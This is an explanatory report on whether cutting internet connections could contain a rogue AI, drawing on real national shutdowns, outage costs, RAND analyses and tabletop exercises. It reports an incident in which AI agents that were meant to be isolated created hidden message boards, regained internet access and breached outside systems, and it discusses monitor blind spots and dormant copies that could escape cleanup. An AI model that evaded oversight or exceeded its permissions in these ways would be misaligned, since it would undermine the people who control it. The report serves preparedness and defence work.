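Anyone with suitable hardware can obtain a complete copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. Most of the strongest models are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's service. The gap in capability between the two groups therefore shows how far a legally available copy would fall short of the strongest models after network connections are cut.

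By one measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

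Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks models could complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a delay of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. This may be because some models had seen the public questions, or very similar ones, during training. If so, the private benchmarks measure the delay more accurately.

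The ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computers could help a rogue AI spread. Open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind in this area, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger. Even the longest estimate is under a year. Models about as capable as the best public ones of early 2026 already exist as complete copies outside their developers' control, and cutting a network would not remove them. Most run for people who chose to install them, so their presence is not itself a loss of control.

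Closed weights make a difference only while they stay private. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, or the model copied them out, the thief or the model would immediately have a complete copy, as capable as the original, but running it would still require a large enough server.

### Agents that depend on a hosted model

An agent that relies on a hosted model stops when it loses contact with the provider, but its earlier work can survive. Suppose an agent on an office computer has to collect sales figures from ten branches and write a report. After each branch, its software sends the results to the model, which returns the next step. If the connection fails after the third branch, the agent stops but keeps the figures it has collected. A program it started earlier, such as a scheduled backup, may also keep running because it needs no further decisions from the model. When the connection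 returns, the software may be able to resume with the fourth branch.

The cut has this effect only if it separates the agent from every data centre that could answer its requests. A large provider may have data centres on both sides of a border, so blocking traffic across it could leave agents on both sides fully working. Revoking the agents' access avoids this problem, so cutting the network would be worth considering only if the provider could not tell which requests to refuse or had lost control of the model.

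Software that now relies on a hosted model can often use an open-weight one instead. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server has to pay for the hardware and accept a model several months behind hosted ones in capability. Its agents can then keep working when the outside connection fails, which helps in an ordinary outage but also means that cutting that connection wouldn't stop them in an emergency.

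## Real internet shutdowns and outages: how complete they were and what they cost

Governments have disconnected whole countries many times, and monitoring organisations have measured how much traffic still got through. The digital rights group Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023 (*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, 2026). The Internet Society recorded 916 over seven years, 70.8 per cent of which lasted a day or less (*Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025*). The two organisations clearly count differently, since Access Now's total for 2025 alone is about a third of the Internet Society's seven-year total. Accidental failures at telecom companies add evidence about who gets hurt, because they strike without warning.

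### How completely governments cut off their countries

Egypt's government made the country's internet providers disconnect in the early hours of 28 January 2011, during mass protests. Within about half an hour, roughly 90% of Egyptian networks had disappeared from the world's routing tables. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Service returned on 2 February.

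Afghanistan's shutdown in 2025 was about as fast and more complete. The Taliban had already cut fibre-optic internet in as many as 15 provinces to "prevent immorality", and on 29 September they extended the ban nationwide. Kentik (2025), a company that analyses network traffic, called it the country's first nationwide shutdown. Belson's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025), which used data from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, reported that national traffic fell to zero soon after 12:30 UTC, although Kabul lagged about half an hour behind other regions. The number of address blocks that Afghan networks announced to the rest of the internet fell from 604 to 197 in twenty minutes, and to eight by the end of the day. *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), by IODA, a project that detects outages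 by probing networks, reported that its probing signal dropped to less than 5 per cent. Connections returned on 1 October, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

Iran has gone offline repeatedly. A shutdown during its war with Israel in June 2025 lasted about a week, and monitors reported that traffic fell by about 97 per cent. The next one began on 8 January 2026, during protests against the government. Belson's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* (2026) reports that traffic fell by nearly 90 per cent in half an hour and reached effectively zero a little over two hours after the decline began. The next day it was less than 0.01 per cent of earlier peaks. Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) describes this shutdown as more severe and more sophisticated than Iran's earlier ones.

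A month after service recovered, Iran cut it again as American and Israeli forces attacked the country. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic fall to well under 1 per cent of previous levels on 28 February and found no marked recovery until 26 May, 87 days later. Even then, traffic reached only 40 per cent of the year's peak, and more than 90 per cent of web requests came from Tehran. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that traffic later settled at about 59 per cent of its level before the shutdowns.

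| Shutdown | How fast traffic fell | What remained at the lowest point | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Within about half an hour | Less than a tenth of networks | 5 days |
| Iran, June 2025 | In stages | About 3 per cent of traffic | About a week |
| Afghanistan, 2025 | Mostly within half an hour | Almost no traffic; 8 of 604 address blocks | 2 days |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Almost at once | 1 of 72 gigabits per second at an exchange point | 4 days to partial return |
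| Iran, January 2026 | Just over two hours | Less than 0.01 per cent of peak traffic | About 18 days |
| Iran, February to May 2026 | Within a day | Well under 1 per cent of traffic | 87 days |

The Ugandan figures come from Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), which describes how the country's regulator made mobile operators suspend public internet access before a presidential election. The figures include traffic between networks inside the country, while most of the other measurements cover only a country's connection to the outside world.

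Determined governments can therefore stop 97 to more than 99.9 per cent of a country's traffic within hours and keep it stopped for months. But the share of traffic stopped is a poor measure of whether a shutdown would disable an AI, because a shutdown that cuts off most people can still leave enough capacity for a few machines. The Ugandan exchange point still carried one gigabit per second, about 1.4 per cent of its normal traffic. If nothing else had been using that capacity, a 500-gigabyte copy of a model could have crossed in a little over an hour. Copies that only exchange short messages would need far less.

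### What stayed connected

Authorities deliberately left some connections working. During Iran's second shutdown of 2026, Cloudflare found evidence supporting reports that selected users, some with special "white SIM cards", could still reach approved sites. In the Afghan province of Kandahar, an earlier regional ban was eased to allow limited connections for banks, customs offices and other important institutions.

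Other networks stayed online because their traffic had never passed through the government's equipment. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) combined daily scans of the internet, routing records and the researchers' own probes from five cities. The number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to about 10,000 to 11,000 in late March and early April. The researchers traced the routes to the largest groups of machines that had stayed visible. About 4,700 of these machines were behind Iran's international gateway, mostly in the core of the mobile network, hosting companies and the state's own backbone. About 1,650 others were on networks that location databases listed as Iranian but that outsiders reached almost entirely through foreign companies, so Iran's gateway could not cut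 them off.

Ten of one Iranian video company's 15 address blocks went through the gateway and were subject to the shutdown, while the other five stayed reachable through a British company's worldwide network. In Afghanistan, the few address blocks still visible at the end of the first day also appeared to have foreign routes, through Pakistan's main telecom company and a US provider.

Satellite links are harder for a government to control because a user's terminal bypasses national carriers. InternetUA (2026) reports that Starlink, the American satellite service, was one of the few ways to get online in Iran in January 2026, despite heavy interference. An Iranian official said in October that the state had caused the interference, and Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026) carried the claim that Iran had neutralised the service. But *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab,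 2026) reports that another official, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead.

Cutting the electricity might not be enough either. Cuba's entire power grid collapsed on 16 March 2026, and Cloudflare saw the island's traffic fall by only about 65 per cent. In another collapse five days later, traffic fell by up to 77 per cent. Generators and batteries presumably kept the remaining connections running. Large data centres usually have backup power too, so a blackout would probably cut off ordinary households before the machines best able to run a large model.

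Cuts within a country can also miss places that officials meant to include. In 2021, the Indian state of Rajasthan shut down mobile internet for 12 hours to prevent cheating in an exam for teachers. Gunsilius and Van Dijcke (2023) mapped the affected area from phone location signals in *Free Discontinuity Regression*. Service disappeared across most of the state, but an unexpected pocket in the north-west stayed connected. Nobody had published an accurate map of the shutdown beforehand, partly because telecom regions do not match administrative boundaries.

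### Knowing whether a cut has worked

Defenders who partitioned a network would need to know quickly whether any traffic still got through, and the usual measurements can mislead them. In 2019 Iran withdrew many of its networks from the world's routing tables. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns it left most networks in the tables and discarded their traffic instead. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 80 to 88 per cent of Iran's address blocks remained in the tables, so anyone who looked only at routing data would have thought the country was online.

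Scanning, by contrast, overcounted the machines online. After each shutdown ended, the number of visible Iranian machines rose to about 3.6 times its original level. The researchers probed some of the addresses and found that most of the extra machines did not exist, and that equipment at the gateway was sending the replies. A similar increase during the second shutdown looked like a partial recovery, but their probes found no matching rise in the share of networks they could reach.

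The researchers tested only one address in each block and could not always distinguish a blocked machine from one that ignored unsolicited probes. They also could not see connections inside Iran. If experts with months of data struggle to judge how complete a government's cut was, people responding to a fast-moving AI could easily believe they had contained it when they hadn't.

### Governments cut off their own carriers

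In all these national shutdowns, a government gave orders to companies that it owned, licensed or could punish. Iran had made this easier by routing most international traffic through a state company. When that company acted in January 2026, separately managed state, commercial and mobile networks each lost between 94 and 99 per cent of their visible machines. No government has comparable authority over the whole internet.

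Iran has also spent years building a domestic network that keeps working when it is cut off from the global internet. The Internet Society noted that many Iranian websites, including those of major news agencies, became unreachable in January, so domestic services may also have been disrupted. Still, the aim was to cut Iranians off from the rest of the world while keeping government and essential services running. Two copies of an AI in Tehran might have stayed in contact throughout, and copies abroad would have been almost unaffected.

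Two outages in 2026 show that much of an island's internet traffic can continue when one large provider fails. In March, a power failure stopped almost all traffic from the main provider in the US Virgin Islands, according to Cloudflare. Because other providers were still working, total traffic fell by only about 60 per cent on St Thomas and 40 per cent on St Croix. In June, a broken fibre-optic cable took a large provider in Saint Lucia offline for most of a day, but the country's total traffic fell by only about 60 per cent. Isolating even a small island would therefore require cutting off every provider at once.

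Shutdowns at least show that people can prepare a cut and reverse it on schedule. Sudan shut down the internet nationwide ten times in April 2026 during national exams, for about three and a half hours each time, and Iraq did so three times in June, for about 90 minutes each time. But these governments chose the day, and nothing on their networks was trying to defeat the shutdowns.

### What a day without the internet costs

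Nobody can directly observe how much a country would have produced if its internet had stayed on, so economists estimate the loss by multiplying some measure of how much output depends on the internet by the length of the cut. Their estimates differ greatly because economists disagree about how strong that dependence is.

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a study that Facebook commissioned, took its number from earlier research on how economic growth responds to greater internet use. It treated a shutdown as a temporary loss of that benefit. For a highly connected country, the average cost came to $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. A country of 300 million has 30 such groups, so a full day's shutdown would cost:

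30 × $23.6 million = $708 million

Deloitte's estimated loss is small relative to the economy. Its example is a country of about 60 million people with an output of $45,000 per person, which makes $2.7 trillion a year or $7.4 billion a day. The estimated loss of $141 million a day is 1.9 per cent of that, so Deloitte assumed that more than 98 per cent of economic activity would continue without any internet or be made up later.

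The American research institute Brookings (2016) published higher estimates the same year. It put the total cost of 81 short shutdowns in 19 countries at $2.4 billion or more. Its method starts with the size of a country's digital economy and adds the effect on businesses that depend on it. A passage quoted on a forum page for Boing Boing's *Internet shutdowns cost the world at least $2.4 billion last year* (2016) applies this method to the United States, where the internet sector accounted for 6 per cent of an $18.4 trillion economy, or about $1.1 trillion. Brookings estimated that a year without the internet would cost the country at least $2.8 trillion, about two and a half times the sector's output. It put the loss from one week at $54.1 billion, or $7.7 billion a day, which is roughly ten times what Deloitte's rate gives for a country of that size. A widely used online calculator from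 the monitoring group NetBlocks builds on the Brookings method, according to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.

Gunsilius and Van Dijcke tried to measure the loss instead of deriving it from the size of the digital economy. During the Rajasthan shutdown, some phones kept recording their position by satellite and sent the data later. The researchers calculated the share of these signals that came from within 150 metres of a shop, factory or other business, and compared it with the three previous Sundays. At the edge of the shutdown area, business activity fell by about 35 per cent. Because movement is an imperfect guide to output, they also gave a more cautious figure of 25 per cent. They found no sign that people made up for the lost activity the next day.

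These figures may be too high for an ordinary day, because hundreds of thousands of people were sitting the exam, which could itself have changed where they and their families went. The researchers also had to rely on the roughly one-quarter of phone signals that remained. But they give good reasons to think older estimates are too low, since those estimates mostly ignored losses in businesses that don't count as digital and used a multiplier from 2009. In Jaipur, Rajasthan's capital, 80,000 shops reportedly closed, many because their customers paid by phone.

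The American economy now produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day. Applying each approach to a country of that kind gives very different costs:

| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one day |
|---|---|
| Deloitte's 2016 rate per person, for 300 million people | $0.7 billion |
| Deloitte's 1.9 per cent of output, at today's output | $1.6 billion |
| Brookings' estimate for the United States in 2016 | $7.7 billion |
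| The cautious 25 per cent from Rajasthan, at today's output | $21 billion |

The highest figure is about 30 times the lowest. The Rajasthan result may not transfer to a country where people have more ways to pay. But the lowest figure is almost certainly out of date, because prices and incomes have risen since 2016 and many more businesses now keep their files and software in remote data centres. Deloitte warned that its figures could be too high for a very short shutdown, since customers may buy the same things the next day. It also expected long or repeated shutdowns to cost much more, as companies lose suppliers and postpone investment.

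Recent figures from real shutdowns are also hard to interpret. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* (2026) gives a cost of 5 trillion rials a day. At the market exchange rate then, that was less than $5 million for a country of about 92 million people. Deloitte's rate for moderately connected countries would give about $60 million a day. The Iranian figure probably leaves out most indirect losses, or else someone confused the two units people commonly use for Iranian currency.

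### When people cannot call for help

On 8 July 2022, a mistake during an upgrade overloaded the central routers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service, and full recovery took about 26 hours. Debit card payments failed across the country because the payment network depended on Rogers.

Many Rogers customers also could not reach the emergency number, 911. For emergency calls, the partial failure was more dangerous than a total one, because a mobile phone with no signal from its own carrier can usually make an emergency call through another. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed attached to a network that could not complete the call.

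Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, had a smaller failure with worse known consequences. During an upgrade on 18 September 2025, customers in several states and territories lost access to the emergency number for around 13 hours. Several hundred calls failed, and investigators linked at least two deaths to the outage. The company's monitoring did not raise the alarm because ordinary calls still went through, and Optus was slow to act on the first customer complaints. People who deliberately cut part of a network could also miss the loss of emergency calls if they checked only whether most traffic was flowing.

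Such failures remain common. On 6 January 2026, customers of Orange in Guinea lost phone and internet service for about three hours. On 14 January, a software fault disrupted calls and data for Verizon's mobile customers across the United States, and the company did not resolve it until late that evening.

Government-ordered shutdowns cause similar harm over longer periods. Human Rights Watch's *Afghanistan* (2025) reports that the shutdowns there impeded education, commerce, the media and healthcare. The bans especially harmed women and girls, many of whom studied online because the Taliban had barred them from secondary schools and universities. A hospital that lost its connection during a brief shutdown to stop a dangerous AI would face the same practical problems.

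### When the repair needs the broken network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command that accidentally disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A fault in the tool that checks such commands let it through. Facebook's name servers, the machines other computers use to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres and automatically stopped announcing their addresses. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

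The engineers understood the problem fairly quickly but could not reach the equipment remotely. Their usual repair tools ran on the network that had failed, and so did much of the company's internal communication. Staff had to travel to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. They restored services gradually because a sudden return of all the traffic could have caused new failures.

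Rogers had the same difficulty the following year. Its engineers managed the network through the network itself, and some relied on Rogers phones. They needed about 14 hours to reach the records they used to find the cause.

Facebook and Rogers were repairing accidents, with full knowledge of their own systems and no opponent. Defenders who deliberately cut a large part of the internet would have a harder job, because they would also have to find and clean machines belonging to many other people. In the Emotet case, police sent a removal file to infected computers over the internet, which a wide cut would prevent. Security companies could not deliver updates either, and response teams in different countries would need another way to communicate. Defenders can reduce these problems by setting up separate communications equipment before the cut.

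### Bystanders of a narrower cut

Acting against particular names or servers avoids most of this harm if it works as intended. In June 2014 a US court order gave Microsoft control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that lets customers keep a fixed name for a computer whose numeric address changes. Microsoft said criminals were using more than 18,000 names under these domains to control two families of malware. It planned to block those names and let everyone else's traffic through.

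Microsoft's servers could not handle all the requests for the No-IP domains it had taken over. No-IP said that about 4 million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working, including names people used to reach home security cameras and small business servers. If both companies' figures are right, Microsoft was targeting fewer than one in 200 of the names it disrupted. Microsoft acknowledged a technical error, returned the domains within days and settled with No-IP. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never asked it to remove the malicious names. Such a request might have achieved much the same result without an outage.

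The operation did hurt some of its intended targets. A Kaspersky researcher estimated that it had affected about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the company was tracking. But even with the right legal authority and an accurate list of targets, a botnet takedown can harm bystanders if the defenders' equipment is inadequate.

Errors in shared services spread widely. On 5 May 2026 the registry for Germany's .de domain began issuing faulty digital signatures during routine maintenance, as Ohlsen describes. Computers around the world that check these signatures rejected every .de address until the registry fixed the fault late that evening. The websites' servers and cables worked normally throughout.

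### Local cuts against wide ones

The easiest and least disruptive cut that could isolate an AI is around a single building whose owner cooperates. The building has few connections, the owner knows where they are, and hardly anyone outside loses service. Staff can inspect the equipment and traffic to check whether the cut is complete. But this works only if defenders know that every copy is inside. With a national shutdown, defenders don't have to find individual machines, but they cut off everyone else, and the machines inside the border can still communicate with one another.

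Even on Deloitte's low estimate, disconnecting a country of 300 million people would cost about $708 million a day, compared with $2.4 million for a city of one million. The cut would have to last until somebody had removed the AI. About three months passed between the seizure of Emotet's servers and the clean-up of its bots. Disconnecting the country for 90 days would cost about $64 billion at Deloitte's daily rate, and by Deloitte's reasoning a shutdown that long would cost more per day than a short one.

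Slowing traffic would cost much less than a full shutdown, but it would also achieve much less. Deloitte put the cost of halving internet speeds at 0.15 per cent of daily output, less than a tenth of the cost of a full shutdown in its example of a highly connected country. At half speed, copying a 500-gigabyte model over a typical home connection would take 22 hours instead of 11.

Governments usually limit the damage by exempting whatever they consider essential, as Iran did for selected users and the Taliban did for banks and customs offices. In an emergency cut against an AI, they would have even stronger reasons to exempt hospitals, power companies, payment systems and emergency lines. Each exemption would save money and perhaps lives, but a copy of the AI on an exempted network could stay connected.

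## What analysts and crisis exercises conclude about disconnecting a rogue AI

Very few analysts have studied whether disconnecting a rogue AI would work. The most detailed treatment is a RAND paper by Vermeer about an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat to people everywhere and to the continuity of the American government. Vermeer looked only at global responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

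That choice excludes local measures, such as isolating one network or cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer left them out because of the paper's scope, but expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy. The paper therefore covers the hardest version of the task, and its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to disconnecting a single building.

### Three responses with global reach

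One response would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage computers and power grids on the ground. Each detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, and nobody can tell how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

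Another response is to use specialised AI tools. One kind would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A tool able to defeat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

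The remaining response is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and the paper sets out the many assumptions behind proposals for a shutdown.

### Why a global shutdown would probably be incomplete

Vermeer examined three ways to shut down the internet, which defenders could try together. In one, the large backbone companies that connect other networks would all withdraw their address announcements at once, making nearly the whole internet unreachable. But most of these companies are probably foreign, so the American government could not simply order them to do it. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it. Smaller networks would also keep their links to one another, and Vermeer thinks a highly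 capable AI might find usable routes among them.

Disabling the domain name system looks easier because twelve organisations run the servers at the top of its hierarchy, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in allied countries. But many other computers keep copies of directory entries, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The loss would affect people far more than software. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem", because programs can reach one another by numeric address without it.

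Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but Vermeer thinks it couldn't be done completely in time to help. The paper cites more than 1,500 active exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Thousands of people at hundreds of sites would have to unplug equipment, and nearly every government would have to agree. Even then, satellites and private links between large companies would remain.

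A partial disconnection could still seriously impede a rogue AI, because a small share of internet exchange points carries a disproportionate share of the traffic. How much it would help depends on what the AI needed to send. If a copy were left with a connection of 1 megabit per second, it would need about 46 days to send a 500-gigabyte model, but less than a tenth of a second to send a 10-kilobyte message. A partial disconnection could therefore almost stop a large model from copying itself while barely affecting coordination between existing copies.

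None of these methods would eradicate the AI. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should prepare coordinated local and national responses before a crisis.

A national cut is more realistic than a global one. Vermeer notes that American backbone companies might isolate the United States from the rest of the world if they all withdrew their routing announcements. The governments of Iran and Afghanistan came close to isolating their countries, but the United States has far more international connections, with many more owners.

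### Officials' choices in a simulated crisis

RAND also ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency to find out what officials would want to do about a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the President.

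In the first half of each run, a massive cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

In the first half of the exercise, participants were mainly concerned with who the attacker was. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require the United States to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and quick cooperation with China to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. The government could not do all of these at once, and the wrong choice might have started a conflict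 with China, whose help it most needed.

Participants therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They were much less sure about larger disconnections. In every run, they questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machinery across the country. They also wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, but had only the government's general list of critical sectors.

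Many participants in the exercise said that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about disconnection, because the scenario had already placed the agents all over the world, and participants discussed possible network cuts without simulating their effects. The exercise is more useful for showing what decision-makers would lack. The two RAND publications are also not independent, since Vermeer helped write both. Gruetzemacher, whose response plan builds on Vermeer's work, peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

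Officials in Europe had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The scenario involved criminals misusing an AI model, not a rogue AI. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations were too slow to help.

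Such delays could determine whether cutting connections is worthwhile. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may be ineffective if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

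### How far the botnet comparison holds

Botnet takedowns are the best available precedent for disconnecting a rogue AI. They work largely because bots need an operator to give them new tasks, but a complete copy of an AI might choose its own. Copies with the same weights might also have the same aims, and they could continue a plan they had shared before they were disconnected. If so, isolating them would leave much of the danger in place.

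The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how AI agents respond when a channel closes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to be kept apart but found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, erasing the messages in the process. Within days the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's agents also used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communication.

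This recovery resembles those of Kimwolf's operators, who got around blocks within hours. But it did not test partition, because the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board and were not trying to keep the agents apart. OpenAI also had simpler remedies. It could end the test runs, and it later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

The same incident suggests that partitioning a network could weaken a group of agents even if it stopped none of them. OpenAI concluded that the agents pooled work and computing power, which made them far more capable than any would have been alone. But some agents obstructed others' work, and some read the messages and refused to take part. Isolated copies of a rogue AI might likewise do different things instead of following one plan.

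A large model's size helps defenders, because the model takes far longer to copy than a bot program and needs a specialised server. These servers are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and most belong to companies with a strong interest in knowing who is using them. An AI that depended on them should therefore be easier to find than a botnet.

Defenders can use this advantage only if someone tracks the hardware. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. The advantage would also shrink if a smaller model that could run on more common machines were capable enough to be dangerous.

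Defenders may have less time to prepare against a rogue AI than they have had against botnets. Sality's design barely changed for years, whereas Gruetzemacher expects a hostile AI to adapt to each measure against it. Some AI agents may, however, be open to the kind of deception used in sinkholing. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on to them. Defenders might be able to exploit this weakness, but OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which would make later models harder to deceive.

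Gruetzemacher also describes accidental losses of control, which do not resemble botnets. In these incidents, many AI systems interact harmfully and too fast for people to intervene, although none of them is trying to escape. For example, trading programs at two banks might react to each other's sales by selling more and more. Cutting the connection between them would stop this, because neither program could keep it going alone. For such incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cuts that people can quickly reverse. The most severe incidents might require separating whole national networks. Cutting connections is far more promising in these cases than against an AI that is working to defeat the cuts.

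### Buying time and losing it

A network partition would be worthwhile even if it didn't eradicate a rogue AI, as long as it slowed the AI enough for defenders to find and clean the machines. But a wide partition would also slow the defenders, so who gains depends on which side it slows more.

Suppose a rogue AI is running on 100 servers and the number doubles every day, while defenders can clean 60 servers a day. The table compares this case with four possible network cuts. A leaky cut lets the AI grow by 20 per cent a day, and in two cases losing the network means the defenders can clean only 15 servers a day.

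| Situation | Servers after 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 140 | 220 | 380 |
| Complete cut, defenders unaffected | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky cut, defenders unaffected | 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Complete cut, defenders slowed | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| Leaky cut, defenders slowed | 105 | 111 | 118 |

Even the worst of these cuts leaves the AI on far fewer servers than no cut would, which gives the defenders more time. But the AI still spreads faster than the defenders can remove it, and each extra day of the cut harms everyone who needs the network. A complete cut works even if the defenders are slow, although they need a week to finish. The example generously assumes that defenders can find the servers. If they can't, the AI stays on 100 servers during a complete cut and starts spreading again when the cut ends.

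The strongest objection to a wide cut is that people may depend on the internet more than the AI does. The Facebook and Rogers outages showed that people need it even for repair work. Vermeer argues that nuclear pulses would make sense only if they harmed the AI's ability to reach its goals more than people's ability to respond. The same test should apply to a national or global shutdown.

Cutting the connections also cannot show whether the AI is gone. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which could become active once defenders restored the connections. Leaders would face pressure to end an expensive shutdown without knowing whether it was safe.

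Preparation could limit the harm from a shutdown, which might also make leaders more willing to order one in time. Participants in every run of the RAND exercise wanted backups for critical infrastructure. In one run, they pointed out that they would need a separate, trusted communications system because a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Gruetzemacher recommends securing supplies of food and medicine and adding spare capacity to the power grid.

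### Narrower measures

Defenders have several options that would disrupt other people less than a wide network partition, but each works only if the rogue AI depends on something the defenders control.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down a hosted model | The company that runs it | Copies outside the company |
| Revoking credentials | Whoever controls the accounts | Resources that do not check those credentials |
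| Isolating one site | The site's owner | Copies elsewhere; a complete copy inside keeps running |
| Cutting the power | The owner or the electricity company | Sites with backup power; weights in storage |
| Licensing chips | Chip makers and governments, before a crisis | Chips without the mechanism |

OpenAI's response plan after the Hugging Face incident relies on the company's control over its own models. Software monitors the models' written reasoning and alerts researchers and security engineers to dangerous actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The plan also clarifies who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter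 To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress it was developing this.

A time limit helps only after an alert. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the company did not begin stopping the test runs until 19 July. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. But monitoring can miss many attacks. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic's system had ten chances to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. It detected only eight of them in all ten tries and never detected half.

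*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) announced a bill on 23 July that would let the American government order an AI shutdown. The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models and cut off users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

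The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model. An order to one of them would not affect a copy running on someone else's server. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, presumably for investigators to study, so even a successful shutdown would not eradicate the model.

European law has a similar limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to require the withdrawal or recall of a model from the EU market. A recall cannot retrieve weights people have already downloaded. In the European exercises, governments had some leverage over the developer of the first model but lost it when an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

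Cutting the power would stop a complete copy running on an ordinary server, which revoking access would not. Vermeer suggests cutting power to a cluster of data centres, or to a region, as a less damaging alternative to nuclear electromagnetic pulses. But the weights would still be in storage when the power returned, and a regional blackout could kill people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher would shut down critical infrastructure such as power only in the most severe class of incident, in which leaders would accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

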